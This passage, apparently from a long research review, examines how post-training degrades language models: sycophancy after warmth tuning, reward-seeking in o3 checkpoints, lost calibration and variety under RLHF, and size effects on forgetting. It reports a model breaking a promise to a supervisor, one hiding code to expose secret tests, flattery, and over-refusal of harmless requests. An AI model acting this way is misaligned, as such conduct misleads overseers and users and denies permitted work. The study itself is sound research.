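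The gap between warm and original models also grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. The study's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which are higher than these averages and seem to describe particular models and conditions.

#### The cold control

Any fine-tuning might have made the models less accurate, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). The cold models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13, and these models nearly always made fewer errors than the warm ones. The extra errors therefore probably came from the warm style rather than from fine-tuning in general.

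Response length explains little of the increase in errors. The warm responses were shorter, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but the increase was still 7.0 points after the researchers adjusted for length.

The models seem to have kept most of their abilities. Scores on MMLU's general knowledge questions and GSM8K's mathematics problems hardly changed, except that the 8-billion-parameter Llama lost 8.6 points on MMLU. That model may have lost some capability. The others more likely changed how they answer than lost knowledge.

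The researchers also instructed two of the original models to be warm, without training them. Error rates rose again, by as much as 14 points when users suggested wrong answers, though less consistently than after training. The weights had not changed, so these models must still have had the knowledge. A useful next test would be to ask the trained models the same medical questions again, with instructions to answer coldly. If their accuracy recovered, those errors would not be a capability loss either.

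#### What the same symptom can prove

The warmth training gave the models no reward to hack, yet it made them agree with users' mistakes more often. Sycophancy and factual errors alone therefore do not show that a model has hacked its reward. An investigator also needs to know whether the reward rose as the answers got worse, and whether retraining with a corrected reward reduces the problem. Wen and colleagues ran the second check by rewarding correct answers, but OpenAI's account of GPT-4o includes no such experiment.

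Rewards from earlier training may still have contributed to the warmth results. All five models had already had instruction training, which commonly includes training on human preferences. That training could have taught them to associate a warm tone with agreement, and SFT on warm responses could then have strengthened both. Human writing could also have taught them this association, since people often soften the truth to be kind. Repeating the experiment on base models, which have had no preference training, would help separate these explanations.

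### Training that makes models follow the grader

Researchers have recently studied whether reinforcement learning changes what a model tries to do, as well as which responses it gives. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as a reward model or a set of programming tests.

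Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model might learn a habit of skipping difficult programming tests, raising its reward without reasoning about the grader. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which a model considers cheating on a test but refrains because it expects a grader to notice. It behaves as the developers wanted, but it might cheat if it thought nobody was checking.

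#### Opposite beliefs about the same grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The difference in the copies' behaviour shows how strongly the model follows the grader.

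Setting the grader against another authority matters because a model that learns only what the grader rewards may assume that users want the same thing. In early experiments, the researchers could not tell which authority a model was following unless the two conflicted.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in reinforcement learning. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

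| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it learned anything from the documents, so the main evidence of reward-seeking is how far the rate fell when the model learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

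The researchers also tested neutral choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the model's tendency to follow the grader rose during training, while its tendency to side with users, developers or a fictional law in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little.

These results show a change of aim, not a capability loss. The later version usually kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so it was still able to do so. In the programming style tests, the researchers discarded responses with no valid solution, so a decline in programming ability would not have affected the measure. The training was meant to improve o3's capabilities and included no safety training, so safety training can't have caused the change.

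*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to replicate the o3 study with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It did not find the same growth in reward-seeking. This suggests that reinforcement learning alone isn't always enough to produce reward-seeking, though one failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result.

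#### Why a trait can spread

A trait can become more common during training even if nobody intended to reward it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. The part of the equation that concerns selection is

change in the trait's average = Cov(w, z) / average of w.

Here z is 1 if a response has the trait and 0 if it does not, w is how strongly training reinforces the response, and Cov(w, z) measures how much the two vary together. Suppose 20% of a model's responses flatter the user. If training gives those responses a weight of 1.2 and the others 0.95, the average weight is 1 and the covariance is 0.04, so the share of flattering responses rises from 20% to 24% in one step. This can happen even if the reward is for friendliness or clarity and flattery just occurs in the same responses.

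Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. An earlier mathematical model, in *Physics of RL*, suggests that more varied reinforcement learning is one such pressure because it makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

If a model trains on 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one of them earns extra reward about 1% of the time. Working out what the grader checks could help on all 100, so training has many more chances to reinforce it. Van der Weij and colleagues' framework concerns how common a trait becomes, which is separate from what a model can do.

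Following the grader can also make a model look more capable than it is. Højmark and colleagues describe an evaluation by the testing organisation METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. A model that passes tests this way gets credit for problems it has not solved, so comparing scores from before and after training could miss a capability loss.

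## Lost calibration and variety after preference training

Training on a flawed reward can lead a model to flatter people or argue convincingly for wrong answers. Even an accurate reward can make a model overconfident and repetitive, often without lowering its test scores.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. A model can state its confidence in words or imply it through the probability it assigns to an answer. Researchers often measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. A model that is always 90% confident and right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0.2.

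Output variety is how much a model's responses differ when it answers the same prompt many times. It matters for brainstorming and fiction. It also helps detect uncertainty, since a model that gives ten different answers to a factual question probably can't answer it reliably.

### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 was well calibrated before RLHF and less so afterward. The model's average score on multiple-choice exam questions barely changed, from 73.7% to 74.0%. An exam score depends only on which option the model picks, so it would stay the same if the model became 90% confident in answers it used to be 60% confident in.

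The comparison was between the base model and the finished one, so it doesn't show which training stage harmed calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) tested the stages separately on smaller models and found that instruction tuning harmed calibration significantly, while three passes of RLHF afterwards added little further harm.

Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF also reduces variety compared with SFT, as *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) recounts.

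### Why the objective favours a single answer

Without the pretraining mix, InstructGPT's training objective for a single prompt is:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Here π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after RLHF, r(y) is again the reward, and β the strength of the KL penalty. To find the best possible π, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

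β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective. Ideal training therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales.

Suppose a model gives two equally good answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reward model scores the first 0.5 higher. On InstructGPT's reward scale, that means people would choose the first answer about 62% of the time. With β = 0.25, the first answer's probability is multiplied by e², or 7.39, relative to the second's. The new probabilities are 4.43/4.83 and 0.40/4.83, or about 0.92 and 0.08. Other values of β give:

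| β | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.996 | 0.004 |

At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the second answer would almost disappear. Real training stops well short of this optimum but moves in the same direction. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF with a KL penalty can produce this "preference collapse" even with a perfect reward model. If the two answers had exactly the same reward, the penalty would keep their probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4, but exact ties are rare.

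The formula also shows how rewarding only correct answers can make a calibrated model overconfident. Suppose a model answers many similar two-option questions, giving the likelier option a probability of 0.6, and that option is correct 60% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.6 for the likelier option and 0.4 for the other. With β = 0.25, this gap of 0.2 raises the likelier option's probability to 0.77, although it is still correct only 60% of the time. Sampled answers are now right 55% of the time instead of 52%, so accuracy has improved but calibration has worsened.

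### Raters prefer familiar text

Many prompts have no single best answer, but raters still have mild preferences. Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified one that they call typicality bias. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) explains, raters tend to favour responses to which a base model assigns higher probability, even among equally correct ones. A reward model that predicts raters' preferences perfectly will share this bias, and collecting more ratings doesn't remove it.

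If the bias adds a × log π₀(y) to each answer's reward, then, with everything else equal, training changes the probabilities to

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + a/β).

When a equals β, this squares every probability before rescaling. If a model tells one common joke half the time and each of 50 others 1% of the time, squaring gives the common joke a weight of 0.25 and the other 50 a combined weight of 0.005. After rescaling, the model tells the common joke 98% of the time, even if no rater dislikes the others.

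Some repetition comes from the training examples instead. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters named Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

#### Asking for several answers

If training has only made the other jokes improbable, a different prompt might bring them back. Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling, in which the user asks the model for several answers and their probabilities in one response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." The user's software then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities.

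Liu reports that, in Zhang and colleagues' tests, DPO cut a measure of diversity from 20.8% to 10.8%. Verbalized sampling, which prompts the model to list several answers with their probabilities, recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity without retraining. Much of the lost variety was therefore still available from the same weights. But the prompt didn't necessarily restore the original probabilities, because a model writing a list has its earlier answers in context and can avoid repeating them. The probabilities it writes down may also be badly calibrated.

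### Ten answers with one meaning

Liu tested how a loss of variety affects methods for detecting wrong answers. One common method, semantic entropy, samples several answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates

−Σ p log p,

where p is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers split into groups of five, three and two, the result is about 1.03. If all ten mean the same thing, it is zero, whether they are right or wrong.

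TruthfulQA has 790 questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions. Liu sampled ten answers to each from the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B and grouped similar answers together. All ten fell into one group on 40% of the questions when Liu compared pairs of adjacent letters, and on 79% when a separate model compared meanings.

Consistent answers can be correct. When asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, one model said in all ten answers that they pass harmlessly through the body. But semantic entropy can't distinguish such an answer from a misconception repeated ten times. On the 40% of questions where all the answers were grouped as having the same meaning, it did no better than chance at identifying wrong answers.

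#### How firm are the percentages?

The share of questions whose answers all fell into one group depends heavily on how Liu grouped the answers. On 200 of the questions, changing how similar in meaning two answers had to be to count as the same moved the share from 95.5% to 18%. When Liu instead used models to check whether each answer logically implied the other, the share was only 6% to 9%. That test may be too strict, because two answers can make the same point with different supporting details.

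Answer length also mattered. Liu had limited answers to 40 tokens, which leaves little room for them to differ. On 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens lowered the share of questions with all answers in one group from 32% to 8%, when answers were compared by letter pairs.

The best evidence that training reduced variety is a comparison on 200 questions, with answers grouped by their letter pairs. All ten answers from the base version of Qwen3-14B fell into a single group on 1% of the questions, compared with 28.5% for the instruction-tuned version. Liu did not compare the two versions with answers grouped by meaning, so the 79% figure has no baseline, and some of that agreement may have existed before the training.

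The effect also varies widely between models. Measured by letter pairs, the figure was 5.5% for an instruction-tuned Llama model with 3 billion weights and 1% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Measured by meaning, on a smaller set of questions, the same Mistral model scored 78%.

#### Which stage reduced variety

Liu also tested two series of models, Zephyr and Tulu 3, whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. The table gives the average number of groups among ten answers and, in brackets, the share of questions that had only one group. Zephyr's last stage was DPO, and Tulu 3's was DPO followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

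| Series | Base model | After SFT | After the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr (7 billion weights) | 9.28 (0%) | 8.63 (1.5%) | 8.01 (4.0%) |
| Tulu 3 (8 billion weights) | 9.46 (0%) | 9.02 (0%) | 9.31 (0.5%) |

Liu concludes that DPO causes the collapse and that SFT largely preserves variety. The bracketed figures for Zephyr fit that conclusion, but they represent only three questions after SFT and eight after DPO. Measured by the average number of groups, Zephyr's variety fell by almost the same amount in SFT as in DPO, and Tulu 3's variety partly recovered in the last stage.

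Liu's view gets stronger support from the average uncertainty about the next token in Zephyr's answers, which fell by 10% during SFT and by another 26% during DPO. Zephyr and Tulu 3 both used a β of 0.1 for DPO, so β doesn't explain why Tulu 3 kept more of its variety. Liu suggests the preference data and the additional reinforcement learning as explanations.

### What rescaling can recover

If training has distorted a model's confidence in a regular way, a simple correction such as temperature scaling can undo the distortion. Temperature scaling raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With T = 2.5, probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 become 0.71 and 0.29.

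*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that a model trained with RLHF looked very miscalibrated, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tests. We would expect this if training had raised all the probabilities to roughly the same power, as in the formula for typicality bias. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause damage that adjusting the temperature couldn't fix.

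The formula shows how that could happen. If the reward had favoured the second answer in the earlier example by 0.5, its probability would have risen from 0.40 to 0.83. Changing the temperature can narrow or widen the gap between the two answers' probabilities, but it can't restore their original order.

A model can be well calibrated after rescaling even if its confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes. For example, a model that is right 55% of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 55% confidence in every answer.

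Liu used the model's uncertainty about each token to predict whether its TruthfulQA answers were right. Rescaling those predictions cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.182 to 0.021. But the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), fell only from 0.285 to 0.247. The model was right on 54.6% of the questions, so predicting 54.6% every time would score 0.248, almost the same as the rescaled predictions.

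Token uncertainty still carried some information about whether an answer was right. Even on questions where all ten answers were in one group, it was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Liu didn't run the same test on the base model, so it is unclear whether training destroyed the rest of the information or the model never had it.

### Capacity, a flawed reward or the objective itself

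Competition for model capacity isn't needed to explain these changes. The derivation assumes a model that can represent any set of probabilities, and the optimum still favours one answer. A larger model could get closer to that optimum.

Typicality bias can count as reward hacking when the reward is meant to measure quality, because training then raises the reward by making answers more familiar, not better. But the objective reduces variety even when the reward is accurate. It doesn't reward a model for giving different answers on different occasions or for matching its confidence to its accuracy, and the KL penalty only slows the resulting loss of variety and calibration.

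The objective is therefore the best explanation for the losses during preference training, and typicality bias strengthens its effect. The objective can't explain the losses during SFT, because SFT has no reward. Distribution shift is a more likely cause of those, since *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* found more harm from synthetic training data with an unrepresentative distribution.

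Most of the evidence doesn't point to a capability loss. GPT-4's exam scores held up, a single temperature setting corrected most of the miscalibration in the 2022 study, and a different prompt recovered much of the lost variety. But someone who sees only a model's answers can't rescale its probabilities, and may get the same confident mistake every time.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often they guess on a set of difficult factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

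wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20 has a rate of 50%, although only a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong. The table combines results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

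| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% | November |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% | November |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 50% | October |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% | October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | October |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% | October |

These figures compare finished products that differ in their knowledge, training and settings, so they don't isolate the effect of preference training. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is only 4% at medium effort, so the effort setting alone can make a large difference. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much, since one with just 1.7 billion weights scores 8%.

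Scoring on other tests may encourage guessing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites an argument by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so a guess helps only if it is more likely right than wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and answered 79% of the questions correctly. That implies it answered about 12% wrong, for a hallucination rate of roughly 57% of the questions it didn't get right. A model can therefore lead on this measure by knowing more, while still guessing on most of the questions it can't answer.

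## Whether the losses shrink in larger models

Many experiments on capability loss use small models because they are cheap to train. If the losses shrink as models grow, those experiments overstate the losses in the models most people use. The idea that larger models lose less comes from two early studies at Anthropic. Later evidence supports it only in part, because large models usually also get better training data and newer methods.

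### Two studies at Anthropic

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, studied models with 13 million to 52 billion weights. They used prompting rather than RLHF, beginning each prompt with 14 invented conversations (about 4,600 words in all) in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. This lowered the smaller models' scores on two tests of Python programming but raised those of the models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights.

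The prompt did not change the weights, so it can't have removed the small models' ability to program. Askell and colleagues suggest that the long prompt confused them. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, both the prompt and training the models to behave as if it were there caused a small loss that did not depend much on model size. The researchers warned that more intensive alignment training might still reduce capabilities.

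In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) then applied RLHF to models in the same range of sizes and tested them on seven benchmarks: MMLU, Lambada, HellaSwag, TriviaQA, and three sets of science questions (OpenBookQA, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge). Without examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered the small models' average score and raised the average for the models with 13 and 52 billion weights. With examples, the two largest models scored about the same before and after RLHF.

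TriviaQA was the exception, since RLHF did not improve even the largest models' scores on it. It tests factual knowledge without giving answer choices, so a model can't score higher just by getting better at multiple-choice questions.

RLHF also raised programming scores in large models and lowered them in small ones, although the feedback contained almost no code. But adding example conversations to the prompt helped the largest programming model slightly more than RLHF did, so some of RLHF's benefit in large models may come from better use of abilities they already had.

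#### Why a larger model might forget less

Bai and colleagues thought that larger models' resistance to forgetting probably helped explain their results. A larger network has more directions in which training can change its weights, so learning a new task is less likely to harm performance on an old one.

The researchers did not test this explanation on the language models, but their reward models, which had to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness, offer some support. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest reward model and by 1.5% in the largest. This is consistent with competition in the weights, although judging responses is a much narrower task than answering questions.

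The earlier evidence on size and forgetting was also limited. Bai and colleagues cited work by Ramasesh and colleagues, but Harmon and colleagues note that it used models with at most about 100 million weights. Luo and colleagues later found the opposite trend in models with one to seven billion weights, where larger models forgot more.

#### Other differences between the models

The models in the 2022 experiments differed in more than size. People gave feedback mainly on responses from 52-billion-weight models, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge may have favoured models of that size. Before RLHF, they also trained every model to imitate the 52-billion-weight model's predictions, so all but the largest were learning from a different model. Both choices could have caused more distribution shift in small models.

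The multiple-choice format also tended to raise the scores of large models and lower those of small ones. But the researchers trained larger models for longer, which would normally cause more forgetting.

In OpenAI's InstructGPT results, the largest model lost the most when the prompt had examples, which adds to the doubt that losses shrink with size. OpenAI's reward model had only 6 billion parameters, while Anthropic's had up to 52 billion, so differences in training may have affected the trend as much as model size did.

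### Counting the answers that change

An average score can hide forgetting, because newly right answers offset newly wrong ones. Harmon and colleagues therefore compared each model's answers before and after training, question by question. They counted answers that went from right to wrong as forgetting, and answers that went from wrong to right as backward transfer.

On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of k options at random. If its accuracy before training is a₀, it got (1 − a₀)/(k − 1) of the questions right by luck. They multiply this by the error rate after training, 1 − a₁, and subtract the result from F, the share of answers that went from right to wrong:

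corrected forgetting = F − (1 − a₀)(1 − a₁)/(k − 1).

They count a negative result as zero. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and no wrong answer turns right. F is then 10%, the correction is 0.2 × 0.3 / 3, or 2%, and corrected forgetting is 8%. (Harmon and colleagues give about 6% for this example, which does not match their formula.)

The correction is probably too small. A model that guessed on a question before training will often have to guess again afterwards, and a guess among four options is wrong 75% of the time. If a model with 80% accuracy learned nothing and forgot nothing, but guessed again on every question it had guessed on before, 5% of its answers would change from right to wrong. The correction would remove only 1.3 of those 5 percentage points.

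Real models often repeat their guesses, which makes the problem smaller. Training seems to have barely changed INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, and it showed 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer. Those figures give a rough idea of the noise to expect in a strong model.

#### Results by size and training stage

The table shows corrected forgetting and then backward transfer for Qwen2.5 models, as percentages of all questions. The brief reasoning training produced the s1.1 models.

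| Training stage | 3 billion weights | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | 6.8 / 5.1 | 7.6 / 6.2 | 8.0 / 4.2 | 6.4 / 5.1 |
| Instruction tuning, general model | 8.5 / 10.5 | 8.2 / 11.0 | 8.0 / 8.9 | 6.7 / 8.2 |
| Instruction tuning, code model | 13.0 / 7.4 | 10.9 / 9.3 | 8.9 / 8.6 | 8.4 / 7.6 |
| Brief reasoning training | not tested | 7.7 / 9.1 | 5.3 / 7.2 | 3.9 / 6.2 |

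Forgetting fell with model size in three of the four rows. Instruction tuning raised the 32-billion-weight general model's average score, yet 6.7% of its answers went from right to wrong, so it is useful to count losses and gains separately.

Larger models started with more knowledge, so they had more to lose. Dividing forgetting by Harmon and colleagues' estimate of each model's initial knowledge makes the trend steeper. The 3-billion-weight general model lost about 17% of its knowledge in instruction tuning, and the 32-billion-weight one lost about 9%. For brief reasoning training, the share lost fell from 12% at 7 billion weights to 5% at 32 billion. Further pretraining on code shows no clear trend in the table, but the share lost fell from 13% at the smallest size to 9% at the largest.

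Two categories did not follow the trend during instruction tuning. In the general models, forgetting in the Knowledge category was 6.8% at 3 billion weights, 23.4% at 14 billion and 15.3% at 32 billion. In the Culture category, it rose from 11.7% at the smallest size to 15.2% at the largest. The category names are only a rough guide to what was tested, since Culture consists of two tests, on sports and film recommendations, and Knowledge includes counting objects.

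Models may still give some of the forgotten answers when prompted differently. Harmon and colleagues gave base models worked examples but tested instruction-tuned models without them. Some models trained on code also put their answers inside Python programs, where the grader could miss them.

#### Size or better data?

The brief reasoning training is the best evidence in the table for an effect of size, because all three models were trained on the same small dataset. But a stronger model wrote the example responses, which were probably closer to a large model's own outputs than to a small one's. The small models may have forgotten more because of this distribution shift rather than limited capacity.

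In longer reasoning training, the recipe can explain much of what looks like an effect of size. OpenThinker-7B forgot 12.6%, while OpenThinker3-7B, which is the same size but used a later recipe, forgot 8.4%. The larger OpenThinker2-32B forgot only 2.9%. Changing the recipe without changing the size therefore closed more than 40% of the gap between OpenThinker-7B and OpenThinker2-32B.

### The same training at every size

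*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) trained seven instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 4 billion to 80 billion weights, on legal or medical material. The training used SFT on 60,000 examples, DPO on 126,000 preferences, or both, with the same settings for every model. The paper then measured changes in general abilities and habits with 28 benchmarks.

Researchers found no consistent relationship between model size and forgetting. Smaller models tended to lose more in mathematics, in how fully they answered questions and in citing sources, but losses in reasoning, programming and multilingual tasks did not clearly depend on size. One version of the 80-billion-weight Qwen model gained 0.4% on a general knowledge test after legal training but lost 16.4% on a measure of multilingual ability.

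Model family mattered more than size. After SFT on legal material, knowledge and skills scores fell by 11.3% in Gemma models and 4.3% in Llama models, but stayed stable in Qwen models.

This is evidence against a general rule that larger models forget less, but the comparison has weaknesses. The 80-billion-weight model is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, so its total size is hard to compare with the others'. Identical training settings can also be too aggressive for one size and too gentle for another. Legal and medical training also differs from safety training, so the losses from refusals might follow a different pattern.

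### When a score has little room to fall

The same loss of ability can look large on one test and small on another. Suppose training halves a model's odds of solving each problem, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If all the problems on a test are equally hard, its score changes as follows:

| Score before | Score after | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 96.1% | 1.9 |
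| 90% | 81.8% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 |
| 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 |

A large model that scores near the top of a test can seem unaffected by a loss that would be obvious on a harder test, which is called a ceiling effect. A small model can seem unaffected because its score is already near the bottom. This is a floor effect, and guessing raises the floor on multiple-choice tests.

In Xie and colleagues' tests, refusal training lowered s1.1-7B's score on Math-500 by 71 points and s1.1-32B's by only 18. On GPQA, the smaller model lost 14 points and the larger one lost 25. This reversal is a clear example of a floor effect, because the smaller model had fallen to 25.8%, about what it would score by guessing, and could hardly have lost more. The larger model also lost a lot in Huang and colleagues' study, where training on the same refusals roughly halved its reasoning accuracy.

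#### Format losses within a family

In *The Format Tax*, Lee and colleagues tested a larger and a smaller model from each of two families. Requesting a format without enforcing it lowered scores by an average of 5.8 points for Qwen3-32B and 6.6 for Qwen3-8B, and by 0.9 points for OLMo3.1-32B and 3.5 for OLMo3-7B.

The larger model lost less on average in both pairs, but the difference in the Qwen3 pair comes from a single result, which weakens the evidence that losses shrink with size. Each average covers 12 combinations of test and format. In one of them, logic puzzles in LaTeX, Qwen3-8B lost 16.8 points and Qwen3-32B lost 5.3. Without it, the average loss would be 5.7 points for Qwen3-8B and 5.9 for Qwen3-32B.

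OLMo3.1-32B's loss is small partly because the model did poorly when it could answer freely, guessing without reasoning on 16% of the logic puzzles. Requiring a format with a reasoning field prevented this, so the format appeared to help. On the other two tests, OLMo3.1-32B lost an average of 3.3 points and the smaller OLMo model lost 4.4.

SmolLM3-3B, the smallest model whose size is known, lost 3.4 points on average, less than either Qwen model. Its GPQA score started at 22.9%, below chance, and rose slightly when the prompt asked for a format. On Math-500, where it started at 67.4%, asking for JSON lowered its score by 11.9 points, the largest such loss among the six open models. The GPQA result reduced its average loss, making the model look less sensitive to format than it otherwise would have.

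#### Ten problems lost and three gained

Fan tested for format losses in Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model. On AIME competition problems, it scored 96.2% in prose and 91.0% in JSON. Anthropic has not published the model's size, so the result is direct evidence only about ability, though ability usually rises with size.

On this test of only 133 problems, Opus solved 128 in prose and 121 in JSON. With JSON it missed ten problems it had solved in prose and solved three it had missed. If format made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time. On GPQA's 198 questions it lost 17 and gained nine, which could also be chance. For the two tests combined, the figure falls to about 2%, but Fan decided to combine them only after seeing the results.

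The number of wrong answers on AIME more than doubled, from five to 12, though the score fell by only 5.3 points. If the effect is real, the high starting score made it look less serious. When Opus used extended thinking, its JSON score rose to 94.7%.

Fan also gave Opus 500 very hard mathematics problems, and it solved 144 (28.8%) when answering in prose. With JSON, it failed 41 of those and solved 40 others. Fan attributes the lack of a larger net loss to a floor effect. That is possible if most of the problems were far beyond the model's reach, but it could have lost many more of the 144 it had solved. This result is some evidence that the format did no harm.

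### Losses that size would not cure

Larger models won't necessarily refuse less when the refusals come from policy, as with Claude Fable 5's refusals of medical questions. Greater ability can even lead to more blocking, as when Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1.

Refusals that come from poor judgment might be less common in larger models, but the evidence is mixed. In Jordan's tests, GPT-5.6 sol refused harmless requests from the harder sets less often than GPT-5 mini did, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused them more often than the lighter Gemini 3 Flash.

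Making a model larger would not change a scoring rule that penalises full sentences, or a reward that favours flattery or a single popular answer. A more capable model might even get better at earning such a reward.

### An experiment to separate the causes

A decisive experiment would start with at least five base models of different sizes, all pretrained on the same data. Researchers would train two versions of each model on the same alignment prompts, one with responses written by the largest model and the other with the model's own responses. They would check that both sets of responses were equally accurate and safe.

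The possible causes predict different results. The losses below are invented, in percentage points:

| Main cause | Small model, shared responses | Large model, shared responses | Small model, own responses | Large model, own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition in the weights | 12 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Distribution shift | 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

If both causes mattered, using its own responses would help the small model but not bring its loss down to the large model's.

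Testing whether the losses shrink in larger models would require tuning the learning rate for each size and comparing versions that are equally safe. Otherwise, a model might keep its abilities only because it learned less from the training. The test would also require repeating the training several times.

The tests should leave every model room to get better or worse. For example, researchers could have each base model attempt a large pool of questions many times, then keep the questions it solves about half the time. They would then measure its starting score with new attempts, because some questions would have been selected by luck. They would still have to check for grading errors, refusals and unsuitable prompts.

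Comparing losses between models also requires enough test questions. Suppose training turns 10% of answers from right to wrong and 7% from wrong to right, for a net loss of three points. With 1,000 separate questions for each of two models, chance alone could make their losses differ by up to about 3.6 points in 95% of experiments. About 4,000 questions per model would halve that margin. Even then, most of the differences reported here between larger and smaller models would be detectable only if they exceed about two points.

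## Which changes to data and training method reduce the losses

A developer who can't switch to a larger model can still change the training data and method. Mixing in pretraining text, averaging weights, having a model rewrite refusals in its own words and limiting weight updates to rank 1 each reduced capability losses in at least some tests. Controlled experiments on forgetting help explain why, though most of them trained models on mathematics or science rather than safety.

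### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared SFT with reinforcement learning by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same prompts in mathematics, chemistry or software tool use. In mathematics and chemistry, SFT imitated correct answers from stronger models. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model's own correct answers, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left scores on six tests of existing abilities nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them, most steeply after training on mathematics.

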